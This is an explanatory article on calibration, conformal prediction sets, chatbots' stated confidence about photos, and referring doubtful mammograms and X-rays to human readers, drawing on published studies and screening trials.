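Multicalibration, a much stricter form of calibration, would help to find errors. Ordinary calibration compares confidence with accuracy over all images. Multicalibration requires them to match within many groups of images too, such as photographs taken from above or in poor light. If most of the 20 wrong labels came from photographs taken from above, a single confidence of 0.80 would fail this test, because accuracy would be lower in that group than in the rest. Rabanser and Papernot describe a 2025 proof that strong multicalibration is equivalent to predicting the classifier's own errors well. But multicalibration requires someone to label enough images from every group that matters.

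*JUCAL* points out that ordinary calibration, which applies one correction to all uncertainty, can leave a model overconfident on unfamiliar inputs and underconfident on familiar ones, with the two errors cancelling out on average. Raising the temperature would reduce the overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs but worsen the underconfidence on familiar ones.

### Lists with a guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a prediction set, a list of possible labels that contains the right one at a chosen average rate. The procedure in Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, works with any trained classifier. With 99 labelled images and an error rate of 10%, it goes as follows:

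1. Run the classifier on the 99 calibration images, none of which it trained on.
2. Give each image a score of 1 − p, where p is the softmax probability of its true label. A high score means that the true label got little probability.
3. Sort the scores and find the cut-off. With n images and an error rate α, it is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 100 × 0.9, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest score.
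4. For a new image, compute 1 − p for every label, and list each label whose result is no higher than the cut-off.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.15. If the classifier assigns a mushroom photograph probabilities of 0.70 for an edible species, 0.22 for its poisonous lookalike and 0.08 for a third species, the set contains the edible species and the lookalike.

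The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If the new image and the 99 calibration images come from the same source, the new image's score for its true label is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when all the scores are ranked. The set omits the true label only if that score lands in one of the last ten positions, so the chance that the set contains it is at least 90%. This holds for any classifier, but a poor one produces larger sets.

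Conformal sets are lists of labels that vary in length, so they can be short when the image is easy. Cresswell and colleagues used CLIP to label 20 kinds of object from ObjectNet. A fixed list of the three likeliest labels contained the right one for 95.0% of images. Conformal sets contained it for 94.1%, with an average of 1.68 labels.

But the 90% is an average over all images, not a guarantee for any particular one. If the classifier gives "edible" 0.99 and the true label, "poisonous", 0.01, the set contains only "edible". That set looks the same as the set for an easy image, and it counts among the 10% of misses that the guarantee permits. The guarantee also doesn't hold separately for one-label sets. They could be right only 85% of the time if longer sets contain the true label often enough to keep the average at 90%.

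The 90% is also an average over the sets of calibration images the developer might have collected. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) cautions that actual coverage can fall below the target in a given deployment. With only 99 calibration images, the cut-off could easily give 87% or 93% coverage instead.

### 421 neglected plant species

Average coverage can be high even when coverage for rare classes is very poor. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025) examined this in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* using Pl@ntNet-300K, a collection of photographs of 1,081 plant species, some with thousands of training images and others with only a handful. With a coverage target of 90%, the standard method gave short sets, averaging 1.57 labels, but for 421 species the set contained the right name less than half the time. These species are so rare that they hardly affect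 average coverage.

Many species also have too few test images for a precise figure. A species with one test image can only score 0% or 100%. Ding and colleagues therefore built a smaller version of the collection with 100 test images per species and found a similar overall pattern.

An obvious remedy is to compute a separate cut-off for each species from its own calibration images. This guarantees 90% coverage for every species, but a species with fewer than nine calibration images has no usable cut-off. With eight images, for example, the cut-off would be the ninth smallest of eight scores, which does not exist. The method must then add that species to every set. The average set grew to 780 names, too many for someone identifying a plant to read.

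Ding and colleagues found a better compromise by dividing each species' softmax probability by its share of the training images. Suppose a common species has a probability of 0.20 and makes up 5% of the training images, while a rare one has 0.01 and makes up 0.01%. The ratios are 4 and 100, so the rare species enters the set first. The average set grew only from 1.57 to 2.57 names, and the number of species with coverage below one half fell from 421 to 180. The 90% average guarantee still holds because the calibration step is the same.

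Another of their methods sets each species' cut-off to a weighted average of the standard cut-off and the species' own. Even with 99% of the weight on the species' own cut-off, the average set shrank from 780 names to 7.6. The method guarantees only 80% coverage instead of 90%, although coverage in the experiments stayed close to 90%.

A developer can also give chosen labels extra weight. Ding and colleagues raised coverage for 33 threatened species this way, which made the prediction sets slightly longer. A mushroom app could do the same for deadly species, so that they appear on the list even at a low probability. Missing a deadly species is worse than listing one wrongly, so this would suit the app better than 90% coverage for every species, though users might learn to ignore a warning that appears on most lists.

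### When the images no longer match

All these repairs assume that future images resemble the held-out ones. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) tested this assumption on tissue slides from several hospitals. Prediction sets reached their target coverage on slides similar to those used for calibration, but missed it on slides from elsewhere.

A change in the mix of labels alone can break the guarantee. If sets contain the right name for 95% of common plants and 40% of rare ones, a botanist who mostly photographs rare plants will see coverage far below 90%. If the developer knows the new mix, for example from past patient records, the paper recommends reweighting the calibration images to match it. Changes in the images are harder to correct. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* notes that reweighting then works only if the right label for a given image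 stays the same and the old images cover the full range of the new ones. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) used the classifier's own guesses as labels for new images. This recovered some of the lost coverage but made the sets larger.

Temperature scaling fares no better. Lehmann and colleagues trained a final layer on top of each of 16 pretrained networks, eight of them made for satellite or aerial images. On clear images, average accuracy was 84% and the ECE was below 0.04. The researchers then added artificial clouds. At the middle of five levels, accuracy fell to 34%, and confidence fell much less:

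| Networks pretrained on | ECE under cloud | ECE under cloud, with temperature scaling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite or aerial images | 0.400 | 0.403 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.241 | 0.251 |

The temperature came from 400 clear images, so it contained no information about clouds. Replacing the final layer with a Gaussian process, which represents uncertainty about the layer's own weights, roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled the ECE on clear images, from 0.036 to 0.108. Choosing the network with the best calibration on clear images didn't help, because the networks' calibration ranking on clear images was almost unrelated to their ranking under cloud.

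The clouds also worsened the ranking of errors. Excess AURC, which is zero for a perfect ranking, rose from 0.038 to 0.187. Changing the threshold or temperature cannot repair the ranking. The clouds were artificial and the researchers did not retrain the networks beneath the final layer, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other systems.

Calibration can even make confidence estimates worse. Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling raised the ECE of EVA, another of the newer networks, by 0.018 and 0.034 under the two heaviest levels of image damage. This is probably because the fitted temperature removes EVA's underconfidence, which would have been useful on damaged images.

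Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, to the calibration images, about one for every ten. For single networks, this gave the best calibration under shift in all eight tasks, including reading mammograms, but it often made calibration worse on familiar images. For ensembles, adding textures tended to make calibration worse, and calibrating each network separately before averaging worked better.

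### Google's mammography threshold

In Britain, two people read each screening mammogram, and they recall a woman for further tests if they suspect cancer. Google has built a system to replace the second reader. It gives each case a score and recommends recall if the score is above a threshold. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of the system in late 2023 and early 2024 at 12 London sites run by two screening services. The system read 9,266 women's mammograms as they came in, but its results did not affect anyone's care.

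The researchers had set the thresholds using mammograms from about 2016. After roughly two weeks they compared the system's recall rates with those of the first human readers, found them far too high, and reset the thresholds:

| | Service 1, system | Service 1, first reader | Service 2, system | Service 2, first reader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% | 12.3% | 5.3% |
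| New threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The aim was to stay within two percentage points of the first reader. The first service did this with the new threshold, but the second remained more than five points above.

Unlike the satellite networks, the system still ranked cases well. The probability that a breast with cancer scored higher than one without was 0.98, both in the older data and in the trial, counting only cancers found at that screening. The scores had shifted relative to the threshold, so a new threshold could correct much of the problem. Kelly and colleagues note that the scores are not well-calibrated probabilities of cancer, and suggest that a calibration step might make thresholds easier to set across sites. But a calibration step fitted on the 2016 images would probably have become inaccurate too, as the threshold did.

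They attribute the shift to several changes over the eight years, including new machines, a different mix of patients and more selective human readers. In the older data, the system already recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model of mammography machine, compared with 6.3% on the older model from the same manufacturer. Many evaluations could not have revealed this difference because, according to *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, most test one algorithm at one site on one device.

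Neither a radiologist looking at a single mammogram nor the woman being screened could have noticed the shift. Only someone who could compare recall rates over many cases could see it, and that comparison was informative because human readers had judged the same mammograms. A high recall rate alone might reflect a deliberate choice, since *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of published studies, concludes that the effect of AI on recall seems to depend on the threshold and on how services settle disagreements, not on the algorithm.

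The researchers used recall rates in place of accuracy because they did not yet know which women had cancer. This substitute works best when a shift causes too many alarms. If the scores had drifted down instead, the system would have recalled fewer women, which could have looked like an improvement. Some of the missed cancers would have been found only through symptoms or at the next screening three years later. Screening found only 73 cancers in the whole trial, so a moderate drop in detection would have been hard to distinguish from chance.

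Shifts that affect only one group of patients are even harder to notice. Kelly and colleagues estimate that reliably checking detection in a single group takes 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, more than the entire trial included. The developer of a mushroom app has less evidence to check against, because no second person identifies the same mushrooms and few users report what the mushrooms turned out to be.

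## What is a chatbot's stated confidence about a photo worth?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini usually don't say how confident they are when they identify what is in a photo, but they will give a figure if asked. In tests so far, that figure has usually been too high, and it has often differed little between right and wrong answers.

### Prose instead of a probability

*Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) describes the usual design of chatbots that answer questions about photos. A vision encoder turns the picture into features, and a small connecting module passes them to a language model. The language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

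A classifier trained only on foxes, badgers and dogs has to label a raccoon dog as one of the three. A chatbot can instead write "raccoon dog", "some kind of wild dog" or "I can't tell from this angle", and it can ask for another photo. But its answer can be correct and still too vague to be useful. Calling foxglove "a flowering plant" doesn't warn someone about to make tea from its leaves that it is poisonous. A referral threshold also requires a number, and nobody has defined how often "this looks like comfrey" should be right.

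### Three ways to get a number

*Just how sure are you?* (Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods for estimating a model's confidence into three main groups: reading the token probabilities, asking the model to state its confidence, and comparing repeated answers.

Token probabilities are the closest thing a chatbot has to a classifier's softmax confidence, but they measure confidence in a particular wording. "Penny bun", "porcini" and "Boletus edulis" are the same mushroom. A model that is certain of the species might split its probability 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 between the names, and its top answer would look doubtful. Token probabilities can also be too high. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, had an average confidence of 0.999 on 2,000 questions about pictures but got only 55.6% of them right. Every answer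 had a confidence of at least 0.9, so a threshold at that level would not have caught any of the errors. The paper suggests that the very short answers may partly explain this overconfidence. Users of closed commercial chatbots often can't see these probabilities.

Any chatbot can be asked for its confidence, but it writes the number as more text, so it is unclear what the number depends on. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, studied models that describe a picture, reason about it, answer, and then rate their confidence from 0 to 10. When the researchers swapped the description for a different one, the ratings of Qwen3-VL-4B hardly changed in about 40% of comparisons. That is defensible, because the model still had the picture. It is harder to defend that its confidence also hardly changed in most cases where its own reasoning contained phrases like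 "wait" or "let me recheck". In 78.5% of these cases, it moved by no more than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it showed no general tendency to fall. In one example, the model backtracked six times, gave a wrong answer and rated its confidence 9 out of 10.

Calibration training did not fix this. *VL-Calibration* (2026) trains a model to give one confidence for what it sees and another for its reasoning, then combines them with a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower score (0.9 and 0.3 give 0.45). The design is sensible for photographs, where an error in seeing can invalidate the reasoning that follows. But Yang and colleagues found that the trained model's confidence hardly changed in 82% to 90% of comparisons when they replaced the description. These experiments used mathematical problems with pictures, so the figures for identifying a mushroom could differ.

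Repeated sampling means asking a chatbot the same question several times and measuring how much the answers agree, ideally after grouping different names for the same thing. It needs no access to the model's internals, but like an ensemble it multiplies the computation and misses errors that all the answers share. Senoglu and colleagues tested a variant that averages the confidences stated over five runs, and it improved calibration in one model and worsened it in another.

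### Diagnoses from a black image

Senoglu and colleagues tested the stated confidence of two small models, the medical MedGemma-4B-IT and the general-purpose Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, on multiple-choice questions about medical images. Without further training, Qwen2-VL got 20% of the hardest questions right with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.79, which implies an average confidence close to 99%.

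The researchers also replaced images with plain black ones, and both models still described medical findings. Given a choice of four diseases that cause rashes, MedGemma described a well-defined area of skin discolouration and chose rubella. Qwen2-VL described a hand with "prominent swelling and tenderness" and chose tendonitis, although a picture cannot show tenderness.

Their remedy trains the model on four versions of each question, combining either the real image or a black one with either the original wrong options or substitutes. The model answers each version ten times, and the share of right answers becomes the target for its stated confidence. Another term in the loss penalises the model unless its confidence falls as much as its accuracy when a black image replaces the real one. If the model is right eight times in ten with the real image and three times in ten with the black one,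 its confidence should fall by 0.5.

Averaged over three sets of questions, the ECE fell from 0.416 to 0.155 for MedGemma and from 0.558 to 0.169 for Qwen2-VL. The averages hide large differences between the sets, shown here with the AUROC for errors:

| Questions | Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OmniMedVQA (used in training) | MedGemma | 0.146 | 0.184 | 0.628 | 0.926 |
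| | Qwen2-VL | 0.381 | 0.136 | 0.567 | 0.884 |
| PMC-VQA (new) | MedGemma | 0.445 | 0.097 | 0.533 | 0.640 |
| | Qwen2-VL | 0.504 | 0.058 | 0.517 | 0.703 |
| MedXpertQA (new and hardest) | MedGemma | 0.656 | 0.184 | 0.486 | 0.514 |
| | Qwen2-VL | 0.790 | 0.314 | 0.501 | 0.487 |

After training, stated confidence was a good way to detect errors on questions like those used in training. For MedGemma, referring answers below a confidence threshold would have sent 10.6% of cases to a clinician and caught half of all errors. Before training, the same threshold would have caught almost none.

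On the hardest questions, the stated confidence became less inflated but was still no better than chance at separating wrong answers from right ones. When the models made recommendations only if their confidence was high enough, MedGemma's wrong recommendations fell from 76 to 25 per 100 patients, and Qwen2-VL's from 80 to 20. Since confidence did not identify errors better than chance, most of that drop must come from making fewer recommendations. This still spares clinicians some bad advice, but the remaining recommendations are probably not much more reliable than before.

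In *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) got a similar result without retraining the models. They warned each model that it would be punished for confident mistakes, challenged its answer, and passed the written exchange to a separate language model, which assigned a new confidence. This cut the ECE by about 40% on average across four models, but the AUROC ended between 0.55 and 0.59. The second model received only text, so it could assess how well an answer was defended but not whether it matched the image.

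These models are all small, but larger models may not be any less overconfident. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found overconfidence in every model it tested from three open families (InternVL3, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen3-VL), and the larger versions were no better.

### Naming what is in a photo

*WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test for the large commercial models. Its 3,500 questions ask for the specific name of something in a picture, such as a species, a building or a product. The answer "dog" is wrong if the picture shows a Bichon Frise.

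| Model | Right | Declined to answer | Right when it answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.4% | 0.6% | 47.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 46.3% | 2.1% | 47.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 36.8% | 3.4% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.0% | 5.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.5% | 16.3% | 29.3% |

Nature was one of the weak categories, partly because models often gave a general word instead of naming the species. The models seldom declined to answer, and declining didn't help much. GPT-5.1 withheld an answer on about one question in six and still got seven in ten of its answers wrong.

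The researchers also asked each model for a confidence from 0 to 100. According to The Decoder's *best multimodal models still cant crack 50 percent*, Gemini 3 Pro gave 95 or more in over 85% of cases. At most about 56% of those answers could have been right, even if they included every question it got right. Moonshot AI, which built the test and also makes Kimi, reports in *Introducing WorldVQA* that Kimi K2.5 had the lowest expected calibration error, which was still 37.9%.

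These figures exaggerate the problem for everyday photos. Zhou and colleagues removed every question that five leading models all answered correctly, along with some of the other easy ones, so almost any high confidence would look excessive, as with ImageNet-A. Newer models also score higher. LLM Reference's *WorldVQA* listed a best result of 58.1 by October 2026. But the selection doesn't justify confidence of 95 or more on most of the hard questions as well. A user who asks about an obscure mushroom probably doesn't realise that the question is hard.

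Stated confidence also drops too little when a photo is bad. *Uncertainty as Perceptual Testimony in Vision-Language Models* describes a small test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 30 pictures, some with added noise or partly covered. The model's explanations mentioned the weakened evidence, but its stated confidence stayed near the maximum when the damage was mild. For mildly damaged photos, the explanation may be a better guide than the stated confidence.

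### Permission to say "I don't know"

A chatbot can decline to identify something, which amounts to referring the case without a set confidence threshold. Models differ widely in how often they do this. On 300 questions about what is visible in a picture, *VB* (2026) counted 78 abstentions by GPT-5, 18 by Claude Opus 4.5 and 14 by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Some refusals are well founded. *JMed48k* (2026) removed the images from Japanese medical licensing questions, and GPT-5 declined to answer some of them. When told to guess on those, it got 25% right, close to the roughly 20% expected by chance.

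A missing picture is easier to notice than a picture that lacks the deciding detail. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tested the second case with simulated videos of moving objects, in which either a wall hid the outcome or the video stopped before the outcome was settled. Gemini 3.1 Pro responded that it couldn't tell in 11% of the videos with a wall and 6.5% of those that stopped early. When models answered anyway, they nearly always described events that weren't in the video.

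When the researchers added an instruction to answer "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, the models abstained much more often. Across all the unanswerable questions, including some that made no sense, abstentions rose from 30% to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 18% to 64% for GPT-5 Pro. Accuracy on answerable questions hardly changed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly declined only 4.2% of them and GPT-5 Pro only 1.7%.

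Pramono and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of an open model, Qwen3-VL-8B. It separated answerable from unanswerable videos with an AUROC of up to 0.91, so the activations contained a usable signal of uncertainty that the model's answers seldom reflected. The same numbers may not hold for a photo of a mushroom cap taken from above, but an app developer can easily add the instruction to every request.

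### The decline of disclaimers

Chatbots have also attached general warnings to medical answers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) showed 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and skin photographs to models released between 2023 and 2025, with questions such as "What does my mammogram mean?" They report that the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% for the 2023 models to 1.05% for the 2025 models.

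The second figure doesn't fit their results for individual models. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them on 3.1% of skin photographs but on no mammograms or X-rays. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave them on 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of X-rays and 26.0% of skin photographs. A plain average over the four models is about 10%. Disclaimers did clearly decline at OpenAI, from 34% of mammograms for GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, to none for GPT-4.5.

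The definition was also strict, which greatly affects the results. An answer counted only if it made clear that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, so "consult your physician" did not count. Sharma and colleagues found no disclaimers in Grok 3's answers to written medical questions. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) used a different set of written questions and counted advice to see a doctor. They found that 89% of Grok 3's answers told the patient to seek professional help, often urgently.

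Later studies disagree on how often chatbots add disclaimers to answers about images. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, tested ten chatbots on back pain in November 2025, including ChatGPT 5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They counted "please consult a professional doctor" as a disclaimer and found one in 82.8% of answers to written questions but only 28% of answers about scans, though the scan figure is based on just five cases. On children's hip X-rays, *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* found disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers, although Sharma and colleagues had found almost none in late versions of the same model. The difference may be due to how the questions were worded or to the patients being children.

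A chatbot that adds a disclaimer to every answer doesn't help the user spot the wrong ones, just as a constant confidence of 0.90 can't rank errors. To be useful, disclaimers would have to appear more often on bad answers. Sharma and colleagues found more of them on high-risk images, such as mammograms suggesting cancer, but that pattern tracks how serious the finding is, not how likely the answer is to be wrong. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested DeepSeek R1 on written eye emergencies and found almost no correlation between how often its answers carried a disclaimer and how often they were potentially harmful.

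### Users who cannot see the picture

A sighted person can at least compare the mushroom with the description, but blind people, who use the same models to find out what is in front of them, often have only the description. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026) summarises earlier experiments with blind and low-vision participants. When they believed an object recogniser was right, they were almost as certain of its wrong outputs as of its correct ones.

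When users of image-description tools do notice a minor error, they often blame their own photograph. They may then keep photographing a product that the model has never learned to identify.

Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024), in *Misfitting With AI*, studied how blind people check and dispute such answers. They found many workarounds, but errors remained hard to detect without sight, according to *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026). People try the tool on an object they already know, use touch or another sense, ask a sighted person, or run a second app. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) adds that users learn which mistakes a tool tends to make, and become suspicious when a detail doesn't fit the situation. A user can easily doubt a description of a dog in a house without one, but is less likely to suspect a wrong dose read from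 a medicine box, because a dose is expected there.

That paper proposes collecting descriptions from several models and pointing out where they differ. This is repeated sampling in a form a person can listen to, and it is better than a bare percentage in one respect, because the user learns which detail is in doubt.

Another approach lets blind users explore the picture by touch. *Beyond Being Accurate* describes ImageExplorer, a system that let blind participants explore an image in several layers instead of only hearing a caption. They became more sceptical of the AI's errors. Many displays designed for sighted users, such as heatmaps showing which pixels influenced a label, would not help blind users because they are purely visual.

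## Does referring doubtful images to a person reduce harm?

Referring a doubtful image to a person prevents an error only if the classifier's label would have been wrong and the person gets it right. In studies of X-rays and mammograms, an AI that referred its doubtful cases made fewer errors than the same AI deciding alone. Evidence about harm to patients is scarcer, and the best of it comes from a Swedish trial that counted cancers found after a mammogram had been read as clear.

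### When a referral is worth its cost

In terms of costs, Chow's rule from the first section is to refer an image when p, the probability that its label is right, satisfies

(1 − p) × cost of an error > cost of a referral

Suppose an error counts as a loss of 100 and a referral as a loss of 5. The system should refer every image with a confidence below 95%. At 90% confidence, giving the label has an expected loss of 10, twice that of a referral. At 97%, the expected loss is 3, so the system should give the label.

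Besides calibrated probabilities, the rule in this form requires a reviewer who is always right. If the reviewer is right with probability r, the expected cost of a referral rises to 5 + (1 − r) × 100, and a referral is worthwhile only when

r − p > cost of a referral / cost of an error

If the reviewer is right 90% of the time, the threshold falls from 95% to 85%. The threshold depends on the reviewer's accuracy on the doubtful images, which may be well below their accuracy on ordinary ones.

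Screening programmes must also weigh missed disease against false alarms. *Implementation of a net benefit parameter in ROC curve decision thresholds* (Pamova, Vasilev and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard threshold for acting on a suspected disease as L / (L + P), where L is the loss from treating a healthy person and P is the benefit of treating a sick one. If the benefit of finding a cancer is 49 times the harm of an unnecessary recall, a woman should be recalled whenever her probability of cancer exceeds 2%, so a label of "normal" with 97% confidence would be a reason to recall her.

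### Errors that never reach a reviewer

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 images and gets 50 wrong. It refers the 100 least confident, which include 30 of the errors, and reviewers correct 24 of those. That leaves 26 errors, of which the reviewers missed six and the system never flagged 20. The table varies the quality of the signal and of the reviewers, with the same costs of 100 per error and 5 per referral:

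| Case | Errors referred | Errors corrected | Errors left | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No referral | 0 | 0 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Original example | 30 | 24 | 26 | 3,100 |
| Perfect reviewers | 30 | 30 | 20 | 2,500 |
| Weaker reviewers | 30 | 15 | 35 | 4,000 |
| Weaker signal | 20 | 16 | 34 | 3,900 |
| Weaker signal and reviewers | 20 | 10 | 40 | 4,500 |
| Images referred at random | 5 | 4 | 46 | 5,100 |

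Even perfect reviewers leave 20 errors, because they never see them. Referring images at random costs more than referring none.

The table assumes that reviewers never spoil a correct label, but 70 of the 100 referred images had one. If reviewers are right on 80% of all the referred images, they correct 24 errors and introduce 14 new ones, which leaves 40. In general,

errors prevented = images referred × (reviewers' accuracy − classifier's accuracy)

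where both accuracies are for the referred images. Here that is 100 × (0.80 − 0.70), or 10. Reviewers with an accuracy of 65% would make things worse.

A correct review must also reach whoever is about to act, which didn't happen when police detained a student over a gun alert that reviewers had already cancelled.

### Physicians and uncertain X-rays

*Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* (Farzaneh, Ansari and colleagues, 2023) compared how well an AI and nine physicians recognised acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure, on 414 chest X-rays. The researchers counted the AI as uncertain when it gave the syndrome a probability between 0.357 and 0.643, and checked each physician against the combined judgement of the others.

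The AI was more accurate than the physicians overall (0.847 against 0.808), but less accurate on the 20.8% of X-rays where it was uncertain (0.596 against 0.698). Giving those X-rays to a physician and using the AI's answer for the rest raised overall accuracy to 0.869.

The formula above gives nearly the same result. In 1,000 such X-rays, the AI alone would make about 153 errors, 84 of them on the 208 X-rays where it was uncertain. Physicians would make 63 errors on those 208, reducing the total to 132. About 69 of these, more than half, would be errors the AI made confidently, which no physician would review.

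When physicians instead read first and passed their doubtful cases to the AI, the result was only 0.824. The AI did better than physicians on the X-rays the physicians were unsure about, at 0.794 against 0.626, but they expressed that much doubt on only 5.6% of X-rays. The success of referral therefore depends on how well the first reader recognises doubtful cases as well as on the second reader's skill, and in this study the AI recognised them better.

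The study used X-rays from only 115 patients at one hospital, and the confidence intervals for the uncertain X-rays overlap. The researchers also simulated the referrals by combining readings they had collected separately. They assumed that a physician would read an X-ray the same way after learning that the AI was uncertain about it.

### Two thresholds for mammograms

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) simulated referral on a much larger scale in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, using stored mammograms from the German screening programme. Their AI scores each examination from 0 to 1 for suspicion of cancer. The system labels an examination normal if its score is below a low threshold, raises an alert if it is above a high threshold, and refers everything in between to a radiologist.

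The main test used 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from two screening sites that had supplied no training data. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that a reader flags, and specificity is the share of healthy women whom the reader clears:

| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| AI with referral and alerts | 89.8% | 94.3% |

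Replacing the radiologist with the AI lowered sensitivity by 2.6 percentage points. Using the same AI with referral and alerts raised sensitivity by 2.6 points, and the AI correctly labelled 63.0% of examinations as normal without a radiologist. The gain in sensitivity was smaller than the 3.6 points measured on the data used to set the thresholds, but the thresholds transferred to new data better than those in Google's London trial, which the researchers had to reset.

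Referral improves on the AI alone because radiologists read the cases that the AI handles badly. The gain in sensitivity over the radiologist, however, must come from the alerts rather than from referral. In the simulation, a referred examination keeps the radiologist's original decision, and an automatic label of "normal" can only cause the system to miss a cancer that the radiologist had flagged.

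Other versions that Leibig and colleagues tested show how much the alerts matter. A lower alert threshold produces more alerts, and the changes below are relative to one radiologist, in percentage points:

| Alerts | Sensitivity, 73.8% labelled normal | Specificity, 73.8% labelled normal | Sensitivity, 63.0% labelled normal | Specificity, 63.0% labelled normal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fewest | −0.4 | +2.5 | +1.2 | +1.7 |
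| Few | +1.0 | +1.8 | +2.6 | +1.0 |
| More | +1.8 | +1.2 | +3.4 | +0.3 |
| Most | +3.3 | −0.4 | +4.9 | −1.3 |

When the system automatically labelled the most images "normal" and raised the fewest alerts, it found about as many cancers as the radiologist and recalled fewer healthy women. Its main benefit would then be less work and fewer false alarms. Raising more alerts finds more cancers but removes the gain in specificity.

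These results assume that radiologists accept every alert and every automatic label. The data also exclude cancers that both original readers missed, so the simulation can't show whether the system would find them. Vara, which makes the AI, funded the study and employed several of its authors.

This system scores how suspicious a mammogram is and treats the middle range of scores as doubtful. A Dutch team led by Verboom instead computed uncertainty explicitly, from the entropy of the AI's estimate for the most suspicious region. According to AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, the AI decided whether to recall a woman only when its prediction was confident, and two radiologists read the other examinations. The data included 41,469 examinations, with 332 cancers found at screening and 34 found later.

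*AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy* reports that radiologists would have read 61.9% of the examinations, with cancer detection and recall similar to standard double reading. The AI would have missed one cancer found at screening, according to Healthcare in Europe. This is good evidence that an explicit uncertainty score can identify mammograms that AI can safely read without a radiologist, although the examinations dated from 2003 to 2018 and no radiologist worked with the system.

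### Alerts in German screening

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers a later version of Vara's system in actual use. The study included 461,818 women at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each could choose whether to use the AI. The AI group was the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used it.

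The software tagged mammograms with low scores as normal, but radiologists still read them. If a radiologist judged a highly suspicious mammogram to be normal, the software displayed an alert, marked the suspicious region and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

After statistical adjustment, the rates per 1,000 women were:

| | With AI | Without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers detected | 6.7 | 5.7 |
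| Women recalled | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The 17.6% increase in detection has a 95% confidence interval from 5.7% to 30.8%. The difference in recalls could easily be chance.

The adjustment matters because radiologists could see the "normal" tags before choosing their software. Some read the tagged mammograms with the AI and then switched to other software for the rest, partly because it had better tools for examining suspicious cases. As a result, 59.4% of mammograms in the AI group had a normal tag, compared with 53.3% in the other group. Before adjustment, the detection rate per 1,000 was 6.4 in the AI group and 6.0 in the other group, and the recall rate per 1,000 was 44.5 and 38.4.

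Eisemann and colleagues changed their planned analysis to correct for this behaviour and for differences between pairs of radiologists. They also tested the correction with a placebo intervention that should have had no effect, and they found almost none. This makes the increase in detection fairly convincing, but without random assignment, unmeasured differences between the groups could still have contributed to the increase.

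Much of the increase in cancer detection seems to come from the alerts. The system displayed alerts for 2,233 women in the AI group. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Those diagnoses amount to about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the whole AI group, close to the adjusted difference of 1.0 between the groups, although the other radiologist might have found some of these cancers anyway.

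The study gives only indirect evidence about leaving the "normal" mammograms unread. Across both groups, radiologists found 45 cancers among the 262,055 mammograms tagged normal, about one in 5,800, and automatic labelling would have missed all 45. In a hypothetical analysis, treating every tagged mammogram in the AI group as normal still gave 16.7% more cancer diagnoses and 15.0% fewer recalls than standard reading. Diagnoses still increased because the alerts led to more additional diagnoses than automation would have missed.

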